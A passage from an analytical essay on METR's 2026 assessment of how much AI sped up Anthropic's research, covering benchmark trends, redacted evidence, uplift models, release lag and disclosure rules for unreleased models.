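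On 5 November McCandlish promised, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new precautions it was taking. Five days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and on 30 November Amodei announced some precautions in an essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

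The full analysis does not seem to have appeared by then. Outsiders also could not check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days, because safety work is exempt and, as Tech Trenches points out, the company decides what counts as safety work.

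## What METR found with access to Anthropic's internal data

Outsiders usually have to trust a laboratory's account of its own speedup. But METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November they published as much of their findings as the company allowed.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. It worries that if AI greatly speeds up its own development, extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly.

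### What METR saw and what it did not

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which then redacted parts of it for publication. The public version gives only a summary of the data, which thezvi reproduces. It included:

- benchmark scores and AECI values for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them
- records of how efficient the company's training methods had become over the years
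- headcount, and which members of staff had contributed which advances
- the computing power that went into each kind of training
- staff surveys of self-reported uplift, broken down by team
- lines of code and pull requests, for the whole company and for some research teams
- spending on running AI agents over time
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

The list includes the figures on headcount and computing power that outsiders lack when they try to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

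METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. The two organizations agreed beforehand on a wide scope that left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few other cases, Anthropic declined to provide information it considered too sensitive.

Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout the assessment, collecting data, running analyses and commenting on the work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than these two about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made the assessment much better, but METR also depended on the company's staff to find and prepare much of its evidence. If the staff had overlooked a relevant dataset, METR might never have learned that it existed.

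METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press report carried by NDTV. AI companies do give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, so it had a lot at stake in what METR published.

METR had studied the same subject only weeks earlier with much less access. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate the company's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. For its own tests, METR had ten business days of API access to the model and ran five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Tests like these can show what a model is able to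 do, but they give only indirect evidence of whether AI had already accelerated Anthropic's research, because a laboratory's pace also depends on how its staff use the model and what other resources they have.

### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

METR's best-documented result is about the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

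dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. Over the twelve months to October 2026, then, Anthropic's best models gained roughly 14 points more than they would have at the old rate.

The scores don't clearly show whether this was a steady acceleration or partly a single jump. In Anthropic's April figures, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the old trend, which rose 13.6 points a year. A jump of that size with no change in slope would make a year's progress look about 1.4 times as fast as usual (1 + 5.8/13.6), which is too little to explain the 1.9 figure. METR's evidence also rules out a jump alone, as dprkay agrees, but dprkay thinks the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

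The two readings give different forecasts. If a jump like Mythos produced part of the 1.9, the pace from here on would be lower, at 1.63 times the old rate, because a company can't count on such a jump every year. That would still be a large acceleration. The fit is one person's quick reading of a few dozen points at most, on a version of METR's chart that dprkay had Claude redraw, so it is better evidence that the question is open than that 1.63 is right.

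METR judges that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The evaluators would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. This range reflects their uncertainty after weighing the AECI, the interviews, the surveys and the evidence that Anthropic redacted, whereas the interval around 1.9 comes from a statistical calculation.

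Most of the team came to accept the figure of about 2, but substantial disagreement remained. The team had started out sceptical. METR says a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out and because much of AI progress comes from larger training runs. To double the overall pace, a company would have to increase its other inputs remarkably fast. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against its own expectations, although thezvi thinks those expectations were wrong from the start.

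### How much of the acceleration came from AI

After seeing Anthropic's figures for training compute, METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing, and this still improved the models. But if compute grows at the same rate as before, it adds about as much progress each year as before, so it can't explain why progress sped up.

The remaining possible causes of the acceleration are AI and factors such as more staff, better data or a few unusually good ideas. METR thinks that most of the acceleration in October 2026 probably came from AI. Infobae reports METR's estimate as around 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty, but the public version of the findings offers limited support for a number that precise. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but METR found them hard to interpret.

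METR says that other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and The Indian Express reports that METR saw AI's contribution growing over time. This is plausible, because a better model affects benchmark scores only after staff have learned to use it and their extra work has gone into a later model. A model that arrived in spring 2026 can't have caused an acceleration that was already under way the previous autumn.

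Attributing 80% of the increase in pace to AI slightly lowers the estimate of AI's effect. If the pace had risen from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. The measured pace was 1.9, which gives about 1.7 for AI alone.

The comparison period, by contrast, makes METR's figure understate the total speedup from AI. Anthropic's staff were already using AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so the figure measures how much more AI helps now than it did then. If AI was already making research 10% faster in that period, a speedup of 1.8 over the old pace would be a speedup of about 2 over working without AI (1.8 × 1.1 = 1.98).

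### Why the figure may be too high or too low

METR gives reasons why the figure may be too high or too low. It may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. A programming problem with automatic tests is easier to include in a benchmark than the choice of a good research direction. Naam makes the same complaint about benchmarks in general. If AI research depends heavily on judgement, models could improve twice as fast on the index while their improvement as researchers speeds up much less. METR says it is even less certain how the acceleration carries over to broader, vaguer tasks.

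The ratio also depends on Anthropic's rate of progress between 2023 and 2025, which may have been unusually low. If a normal rate for the company is 18 points a year rather than 15, then 29 points a year is only 1.6 times as fast, but if the true old rate was 12, it is 2.4 times as fast. The same three-point error raises the ratio more than it lowers it, which is probably partly why the confidence interval extends further above 1.9 than below it.

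METR adds that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

The figure may be too low for three reasons. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and a slope fitted to a whole year of scores would greatly understate a change in the last few months. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. Finally, progress may accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks.

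This last possibility worries METR most. It found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the following twelve months. But METR is not confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of these limits changed several times in eleven weeks as more detailed information came in. Readers can't judge for themselves because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

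### What the unreleased models added

In the report, the estimate rose from the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9 once METR included the newest unreleased models, which gives some indication of how much outsiders miss.

A simple calculation shows that an ordinary release lag would produce a difference of this size. Suppose that the pace of internal progress rises to r times its old level at a certain date, and that public models follow the internal ones L months later. For the first L months after the change, the public models still improve at the old rate. Someone who fits a line to the public models over m months will therefore measure a pace of about

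(L + (m − L) × r) / m.

If r is 1.9, twelve months have passed, and the lag is two months (METR's average for early 2026), the public models show a pace of 1.75. That is close to Anthropic's 1.7, which would correspond to a lag of about 2.7 months.

The error is much larger soon after the pace changes, as the table shows for the same speedup and lag.

| Months since the pace rose to 1.9 | Pace measured from public models |
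|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 1.60 |
| 12 | 1.75 |
| 24 | 1.83 |

Public models reveal only half of the acceleration after four months, but more than 90% of it after two years. A constant release lag therefore hides a recent acceleration much more than an old one. The problem would be worst if the pace kept rising, because part of the rise would always be recent.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 supports only limited conclusions. Both numbers are uncertain, and the interval around METR's is more than six times as wide as the gap between them. The two estimates share most of their data, though, so the difference is probably more reliable than either number. A bigger problem is that the 1.7 came from Anthropic itself, whereas an outsider would have had to use Epoch AI's public index, which covers the whole industry and has risen a fairly steady 14 points a year since late 2024.

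It also isn't clear how far ahead the unreleased models were. dprkay concludes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 are probably versions of the same underlying models as two public ones, because they share dates on METR's chart. The unreleased versions score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks the high-scoring Model 4 is a larger model of the Mythos type. If so, Model 4 probably raised the estimate the most, and the estimate would fall if that score turned out to be a fluke.

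Two weeks after the assessment, METR published its tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues found that the models were also improving rapidly at this work. The public evidence is consistent with the internal data, but it can't show how much of the improvement AI caused.

### Why a ratio of growth rates is not an uplift

Anthropic's researchers would probably have to work a good deal more than 1.9 times as fast to produce the 1.9 times ratio, which measures something other than their speedup.

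The ratio describes a series of models rather than the uplift to researchers, and larger training runs would still improve those models if every researcher worked at the old speed.

Gaining index points twice as fast means progressing twice as fast only if every point represents the same amount of progress. If points near the top of the scale are easier to gain than points lower down, part of the 1.9-fold increase comes from the scale rather than from faster progress.

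Redwood Research's rough model can convert the ratio into an uplift. In this model, staff who work X times faster speed up the laboratory by a factor of 2/3 × X^0.55 + 1/3. The middle column of the table shows the uplift if faster staff caused the whole acceleration, and the last column shows it if they caused only METR's 80%.

| Speedup of the laboratory | Uplift needed, if AI caused all of it | Uplift needed, if AI caused 80% of it |
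|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

METR's central judgement would mean that Anthropic's staff are about four or five times as fast as in the comparison period. The table also shows that the uplift is much more uncertain than the speedup. The speedup range of 1.3 to 3 spans a little over a factor of 2, but the uplift behind it could be anywhere from about 2 to about 12.

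The model may overestimate the staff uplift needed to explain the speedup. AI could speed up research without making anyone faster, for instance by running experiments overnight that nobody would otherwise have run, or by making better use of the company's chips. METR's data included improvements in how well Anthropic used its compute. If AI contributed to those improvements, a smaller staff uplift would be enough to explain the same speedup.

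### The threshold and the August risk report

METR published a second report alongside the assessment, reviewing what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August risk report. METR's review was about Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold, which the company's policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in the February risk report and also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR found something very close to this in the autumn, when progress had roughly doubled and people were still directing the work.

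The August report covered events up to 15 July. In the public version, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was going twice as fast. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less sure of that rating than before because models scored so highly on its best tests of set tasks that the tests could no longer show whether a new model was more capable.

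The public report showed which side of the threshold Anthropic thought it was on, but not that the central estimate in the private version was only just below 2. How close the company was to the threshold mattered more to anyone who had to decide whether to prepare for crossing it.

Most of METR's reviewers leaned towards thinking that the models of 15 July had not yet crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that, judging by Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' assessment of the situation in October, the threshold seemed to have already been crossed.

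The two views are compatible, since they concern dates three months apart. But the benchmark data can't show whether or when the pace reached 2, because 1.9 is an average over a year. If the pace jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, it never reached 2. If it rose steadily from 1 and averaged 1.9, it passed 2 around the beginning of May 2026 and had reached 2.8 by October. The actual path was probably between these two, since METR thinks that other causes had already raised the pace in late 2025 and that AI's share then grew. The policy also covers progress in general, while the index measures only progress on tasks that a benchmark can score.

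thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so when the August report came out. thezvi thought it should, for the next report at the latest.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its high-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. They did. A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

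METR acknowledges that the public can't weigh the evidence, compare it with other sources or reach its own conclusions, so it has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. NDTV reports that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration.

thezvi takes METR to be implying that the public argument is merely the part it was allowed to make, and that a stronger case lies behind it. The first half of this is plainly true. The second is doubtful, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Hidden evidence that left the evaluators disagreeing with each other might leave an outside reader less certain than the published chart does.

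The terms let Anthropic remove the reasons for a finding but not change the finding itself, and METR could tell readers that reasons were missing. The September evaluation of Opus 5.5 gave METR's conclusions less protection, since Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. A company that controls which evidence appears still has some influence over how persuasive a conclusion looks, even if that is not why it uses that control.

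Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other companies go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

His argument is strong for evidence about techniques. A rival that learned which change to training had made the largest difference could copy it within weeks, and everyone's progress would speed up. The argument is weaker for evidence about quantities, such as how many times faster each team believes it works with AI, or what share of progress the company credits to AI. Competitors might use those numbers to decide how much to invest in AI research tools, but couldn't learn from them how to build the tools. Anthropic also redacted METR's detailed description of the data METR had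 seen, so outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind.

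## How far outside estimates are too low

Anyone without METR's access has to estimate a laboratory's research speedup by correcting an outside figure. Outside studies measure the uplift of ordinary users, so the analyst first has to estimate the uplift of the laboratory's own staff, who have newer models and better tools. This correction mostly raises the figure. The analyst then has to estimate how much the staff's uplift speeds up the laboratory as a whole, which lowers the figure again.

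### The errors and their directions

| Source of error | Effect on the outside figure | Evidence for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag | Too low | About two months on average in early 2026, perhaps four at Anthropic in April |
| Study delay | Too low | Three to four months for several of the main studies |
| Scaffolds and inference compute | Too low | Large on puzzle games, none for a richer scaffold on open mathematics problems, unknown for AI research |
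| Selection effects | Too low in trials, too high in surveys | TFD's correction raises a 6% time saving to about 20%; only 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey |
| Different people and tasks | Either direction | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of one kind of research task and 25% of another |
| Inflated self-reports | Too high | Developers in METR's first trial overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5 |
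| Bottlenecks | Too high, if the reader takes uplift for research speedup | In Redwood Research's model, an uplift of 4 speeds up a laboratory by 1.75 |

Selection pushes trial estimates down and survey estimates up, because enthusiasts who refuse to join a trial are probably keen to answer a survey. The type of task widens the gap, because a trial in which developers list their tasks beforehand comes closer to measuring uplift on old tasks, normally the lowest of METR's three measures, while a survey about this week's work comes closer to uplift on new tasks, normally the highest. The two methods therefore give rough lower and upper limits. For the tools of late 2025 and early 2026, these are about 1.04 to 1.22 from METR's follow-up trial and 3 from its survey's question on speed.

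Laboratory staff also differ from the people in outside studies. They start using each model earlier, which probably increases their speedup, but they spend much of their time deciding what to try next, and AI may help less with that than with programming.

Estimates based on benchmark scores also overstate the uplift, for both insiders and outsiders, if they count every code change that passes a benchmark's tests as finished work. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems.

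### The effect of time

The release lag and the study delay are the easiest errors to put into numbers, because both amount to a number of months. The conversion needs an assumption about how fast uplift grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a median estimate in August 2026 that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. If an outside study measures an uplift of U₀, and the gain doubles every D months, the uplift t months later is

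U = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D).

If an outside study measures an uplift of 1.5, the gain is 0.5. With a doubling time of five months, the gain grows to 0.66 and the uplift to 1.66 after a release lag of two months. If the study also took five months to appear, the total lag is seven months, the gain is 1.32 and the uplift is 2.32. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the growth of uplift inside a laboratory well enough to show which row is right.

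| Gain doubles every | Uplift after 2 months | Uplift after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.79 | 3.52 |
| 5 months | 1.66 | 2.32 |
| 8 months | 1.59 | 1.92 |
| 12 months | 1.56 | 1.75 |

The choice of row makes little difference over two months but a large one over seven, and self-reports support almost any row. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 2.5 on average in February and, according to The Indian Express, at about 12 in October, so the reported gain doubled roughly every three months. Respondents to METR's survey recalled a gain in value of 0.3 for March 2025 and reported 1.0 for March 2026, so their gain doubled in about seven months. They expected 1.5 by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

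The formula fails when AI slows people down. METR's first trial found an uplift of about 0.84, which is a gain of −0.16, so doubling the gain would predict that better models slow developers even more. The formula also carries over any error in the starting figure. METR's follow-up trial estimated an uplift of 1.22 for returning developers, with an interval that included a slowdown. If the gain doubled every five months, 1.22 with the tools of August 2025 would become about 1.58 by March 2026, very close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic's staff that spring. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be luck.

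Even a laboratory's own figures go out of date quickly. METR's Thomas Kwa noted that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code probably described the first half of the second quarter of 2026. If the exponential trend continued, the rise exceeded tenfold by the end of the quarter, and his formula would give an uplift of at least 3.16 rather than 2.83.

### When a better model barely changes the total

Uplift keeps compounding in the growth formula, but it can stall in the bottleneck formula. Suppose AI speeds up half of a researcher's work by a factor of 6 and leaves the other half alone. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/6 = 0.583 of the original time, an uplift of 1.71. If a new internal model doubles the factor to 12, the job takes 0.542 of the original time and the uplift is 1.85, so the researcher gets only 8% more done.

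If a model speeds up half of a day's work by a factor of 6, that half accounts for only one seventh of the time the work now takes, so a newer model that speeds it up further can save little more. An outside study that used the weaker model would therefore understate the uplift only slightly, even if the newer model were much better at those tasks.

The two factors match what Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos 5 (about 6) and for the newest internal model (about 12). If staff were thinking of the tasks they hand to Claude, both reports could be accurate even if their work as a whole sped up by less than 10%.

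The result changes completely if the stronger model can also do more of the work.

| Share of work sped up | Uplift at a factor of 6 | Uplift at a factor of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| 70% | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| 80% | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 5.71 |

Increasing the automated share of the work from 50% to 70%, with the factor held at 6, raises the uplift from 1.71 to 2.40, five times the gain from doubling the factor. An equal increase in the share raises the uplift more when more of the work is already automated. An outside estimate can therefore be nearly right for a while and then fall far behind within a few model generations.

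There is good evidence that the share is growing. OpenAI's agents succeeded alone at 13% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks in March and 35% in October, and Anthropic says the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

It is harder to tell whether AI also speeds up the search for good ideas. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who says AI has led to very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But a commenter on Kwa's post described a product development team that tests more ideas more easily and still finds good ones about as often as before. AI research may be closer to the researcher's account, because a training run produces a score, which a new product feature often lacks. If so, AI could speed up a larger share of research work than studies of software companies suggest.

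People can also choose projects that suit the models. In the spring, Todd reasoned that Opus 4.6 should let researchers automate less than half their work, because it completed 14-hour tasks only half the time and was 80% reliable only on tasks of about an hour. That implied an uplift below 2, but he made an exception for researchers who could switch to projects that need huge amounts of basic engineering. A laboratory with thousands of agents has a strong reason to look for such projects, whereas the developers in a trial mostly work on the tasks their own software needs.

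### From an outside reading to a laboratory's speedup

This estimate starts with an uplift of 1.5 for outside users in March 2026, which is near the low end of the 1.4 to 2 in METR's survey question on value and close to the 1.46 that He and colleagues estimated from one company's records. METR's assessment of Anthropic ended seven months later, in October, and Anthropic's staff had models about two months ahead of the public ones, so the gain has nine months to grow. Redwood's model then converts staff uplift into research speedup.

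| Gain doubles every | Staff uplift in October | Speedup of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.00 | 1.95 |
| 5 months | 2.74 | 1.49 |
| 8 months | 2.09 | 1.33 |
| 12 months | 1.84 | 1.27 |

Kokotajlo's five-month lag gives a laboratory speedup almost equal to the outside uplift used to calculate it. An outsider who mistook the March uplift of 1.5 for the laboratory's research speedup would have had the right figure for October, because the errors from ignoring the lag and the bottlenecks happened to cancel.

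METR's central estimate is higher and implies that AI alone sped up Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which requires an uplift of about 3.7 in Redwood's model. For uplift to rise that far from 1.5 in nine months, the gain (uplift minus 1) would have to double every 3.7 months. The starting figure of 1.5 could also be too low. If it was 2, the top of the survey's range, a five-month doubling time gives a laboratory speedup of 1.85, compared with 1.41 from the bottom of the range.

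If METR is right, an outside estimate of 1.5 captured less than a fifth of the gain that Anthropic's staff were getting by October (0.5 out of 2.7). As an estimate of the laboratory's speedup, the same 1.5 was only about 12% too low. People who disagree about how misleading outside studies are may be thinking of different quantities.

The calculation leaves out scaffolds and compute, which would raise the result, and errors in the starting figure, which could raise or lower it. The laboratory's speedup also depends on Redwood's exponents. A staff uplift of 2.74 speeds up the laboratory by a factor of only 1.24 with a labour exponent of 0.3, and by 1.68 with an exponent of 0.7.

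### The dispute over the size of the gap

The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are counted. thezvi, who quotes him, agrees that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single step and nothing else having changed. The best evidence for Wildeford's view is that METR, which included the newest unreleased models, estimated the acceleration at 1.9, while Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7. But 1.7 was already a large acceleration, so the unreleased models only added to it.

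Public data can also be more informative than Wildeford allows. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration from public models alone. In April it compared how well several curves predicted later scores on four measures of capability, and found that progress had clearly sped up on three of them. The change came with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, though, and a curve fitted to benchmark scores doesn't show whether AI's help with research caused the change.

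An outsider who compared companies would have seen less acceleration. Todd wrote in the spring that outside analysts placed Mythos Preview on the industry's trend, while Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic had been behind on the industry's index, so part of its acceleration may have been catching up. According to Rodriguez, METR also offers this explanation, and suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did.

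There is a strong case that a two-month lag matters little compared with measurement error. Adjusting for the lag raises an estimated speedup from 1.5 to 1.66, whereas METR's survey got medians between 1.4 and 3 from the same people by asking about value in some questions and speed in another. METR and Redwood Research also focused mostly on how Anthropic asked its questions when they criticised its staff surveys, although Redwood added that an unreleased model makes it harder to extrapolate from public models. The two-month figure is uncertain too, because METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered only one month.

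The choice of method affects a single estimate more than the lag does, but the lag may matter more for a trend. If people overstate their uplift by the same factor every year, the error largely cancels out when years are compared, but the lag still leaves out the most recent part of any acceleration.

Some writers doubt that outside estimates are missing a large speedup. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected in May that METR's best-known chart covers only software tasks and uses a 50% success threshold, which reveals little about reliability. He also thinks much of the recent advance came from tools such as code interpreters and harnesses rather than from larger models. A laboratory's staff work faster whichever source the gains come from. If he is right, such tools account for more of the gap between insiders and outsiders than the release lag does.

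Naam has better evidence, because he uses records of real work. He calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He acknowledges that he uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's finding covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's models have improved only about 17% faster than the industry average, so Naam could be right about OpenAI while METR is right about Anthropic. A single outside estimate for all frontier laboratories would then be wrong for both.

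Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection to METR's own number comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that after allowing for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. In Redwood's model, that requires an uplift of about 2.4. The outside estimate of 1.5 reaches that level if one assumes a doubling time of about six months. If Ord is right, outsiders who corrected for time and bottlenecks would have had estimates that were only slightly too low.

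Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models, and almost every version still showed roughly a doubling. Neither point fully answers Ord's objection. To do so, the repeated analyses would have to allow for a jump at Mythos specifically, and the public cannot assess the redacted evidence. However, METR said that this evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, which is a reason to put the figure above 1.4.

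### What Greenblatt expected for 2026

Ryan Greenblatt forecast a 1.15 to 1.3 speedup for 2026, according to thezvi. His other estimates suggest that he meant the pace of AI progress rather than uplift. His April guess of 1.55 for the uplift of Anthropic's staff corresponds to a speedup of 1.18, which is inside the range, and the range itself corresponds to an uplift between about 1.45 and 2. If he had meant uplift, METR's survey would have refuted the forecast by the spring. Todd also converted an uplift of 1.6 to a speedup of about 1.2 that spring, and said the AI Futures team had given him a similar estimate of uplift.

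The right comparison is therefore with METR's estimate for Anthropic in October, about 1.9 in total and perhaps 1.7 from AI. Both are far above Greenblatt's forecast of 1.3. That forecast may describe the whole year rather than October, but it would still be too low. If AI's contribution had risen evenly from 1.2 in January to 1.7 in October, it would have averaged 1.45 over those months.

Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and calls METR's report a big update towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within one to two years. The release lag can't explain his error, because his April guess was about Mythos Preview, an unreleased model he knew existed. He also had good reasons to be sceptical of the staff survey. He could have been wrong about the uplift, how fast it would grow, or how much a laboratory gains from it. Growth alone would close part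 of the gap between his April guess and METR's central estimate. If the gain doubled every five months, an uplift of 1.55 in April would have become 2.26 by October, and the speedup would have been 1.38. That is above his range and well below METR's central estimate, but within the 1.3 to 3 that METR would not find surprising.

### Which outside readings can rule out a doubled pace

Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress, but the uplift needed to reach it is disputed. Redwood's model puts it at 5.3 and the AI Futures Project's at about 8. Kwa's figure is only about 3.5, because he applies Greenblatt's formula for research to all progress and leaves out the third of progress that Redwood attributes to larger training runs. The table gives the highest uplift measured outside the laboratory that would still leave the laboratory below a doubled pace, for a measurement that lags the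 laboratory by seven months.

| Uplift needed to double the pace | Gain doubles every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 2.67 |
| 5.3 | 1.85 | 2.63 | 3.87 |
| 8 | 2.39 | 3.65 | 5.67 |

An accurate outside estimate of 1.3 would rule out a doubled pace in all nine cells of the table, and an accurate estimate of 2 would rule it out in six. But few estimates are accurate, and ruling out a doubled pace requires an upper limit on uplift. The highest figure from METR's follow-up trial is 1.22, which METR considers a likely lower bound. Because such a trial probably understates uplift, a low result leaves open whether a laboratory has doubled its pace, while a very high one would be strong evidence that it had.

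Surveys and counts of code tend to overestimate speedup, so they are more useful for ruling things out. He et al. call their main estimate of 1.46 an upper bound for the industry, and it passes in every cell, though only narrowly in the strictest one. The same study found a factor of 1.99 among developers who had used AI for nine months, and this estimate fails in three cells. These developers probably resemble a laboratory's staff more closely. An upper bound for ordinary companies also may not hold for a laboratory with better scaffolds and far more compute.

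Trends in public models can rule out an old doubling in the pace of progress but not a recent one, because the release lag hides all of an acceleration at first and part of it for many months. Statistical error adds to the uncertainty. METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 even with a year of data and the unreleased models included. Industry-wide figures are even less useful for detecting a doubling. Epoch AI's index rose about as fast as before during the year in which METR believes Anthropic's pace doubled.

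Public models also can't show what caused a change. In April, Anthropic described its threshold as a sustained doubling "attributable" to AI, so growth in compute does not count towards it. Kwa calculated that if a laboratory's computing power grew eightfold in two years while staff uplift reached 3.5, its research would go about five times faster overall, and only then would AI's contribution reach the doubling.

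A company's own published figure may not settle the question either. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup at less than a factor of 2, and Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No outside method is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.5.

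Outside evidence was good enough while the speedup was small. In mid-2025 the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had given them an uplift of 1.25, which was too high. Even if laboratory staff had had that uplift and were five months ahead, their uplift would have been 1.5, far below any estimate of the uplift needed for a doubling. By March 2026 the top of the range in METR's survey was 2. Seven months of growth at Kokotajlo's rate would raise that to 3.64, which is below Redwood's estimate of the uplift needed and above Kwa's.

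## What developers must disclose about unreleased models

To correct an outside estimate, an analyst needs to know which unreleased models a laboratory uses for research and how much those models speed it up. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules for developers of the most capable models, but the rules mostly concern the models' risks rather than the pace of research. Companies' reports on internal use go largely to regulators in confidence.

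| Rule | Starts | Duty that reaches internal use | Identifies unreleased models used for research? | Gives the speedup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Confidential risk summary, normally every quarter | Not necessarily | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Confidential quarterly risk summary | Not necessarily | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual audit | Depends on the audit's scope | Depends on the audit's scope |
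| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 August 2025 | Report on each model the Act covers | Yes, if the Act covers them | No |

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December and, according to an April 2026 Mondaq article, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the two laws' provisions on internal use as nearly identical.

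Both laws treat a model as deployed once a third party can use it, and developers do not have to publish a report on a new model until then. The unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic in the autumn would need no public report as long as only staff used them.

The laws also require a large developer to publish a framework that covers, in the words of the California law, "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The developer must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule.

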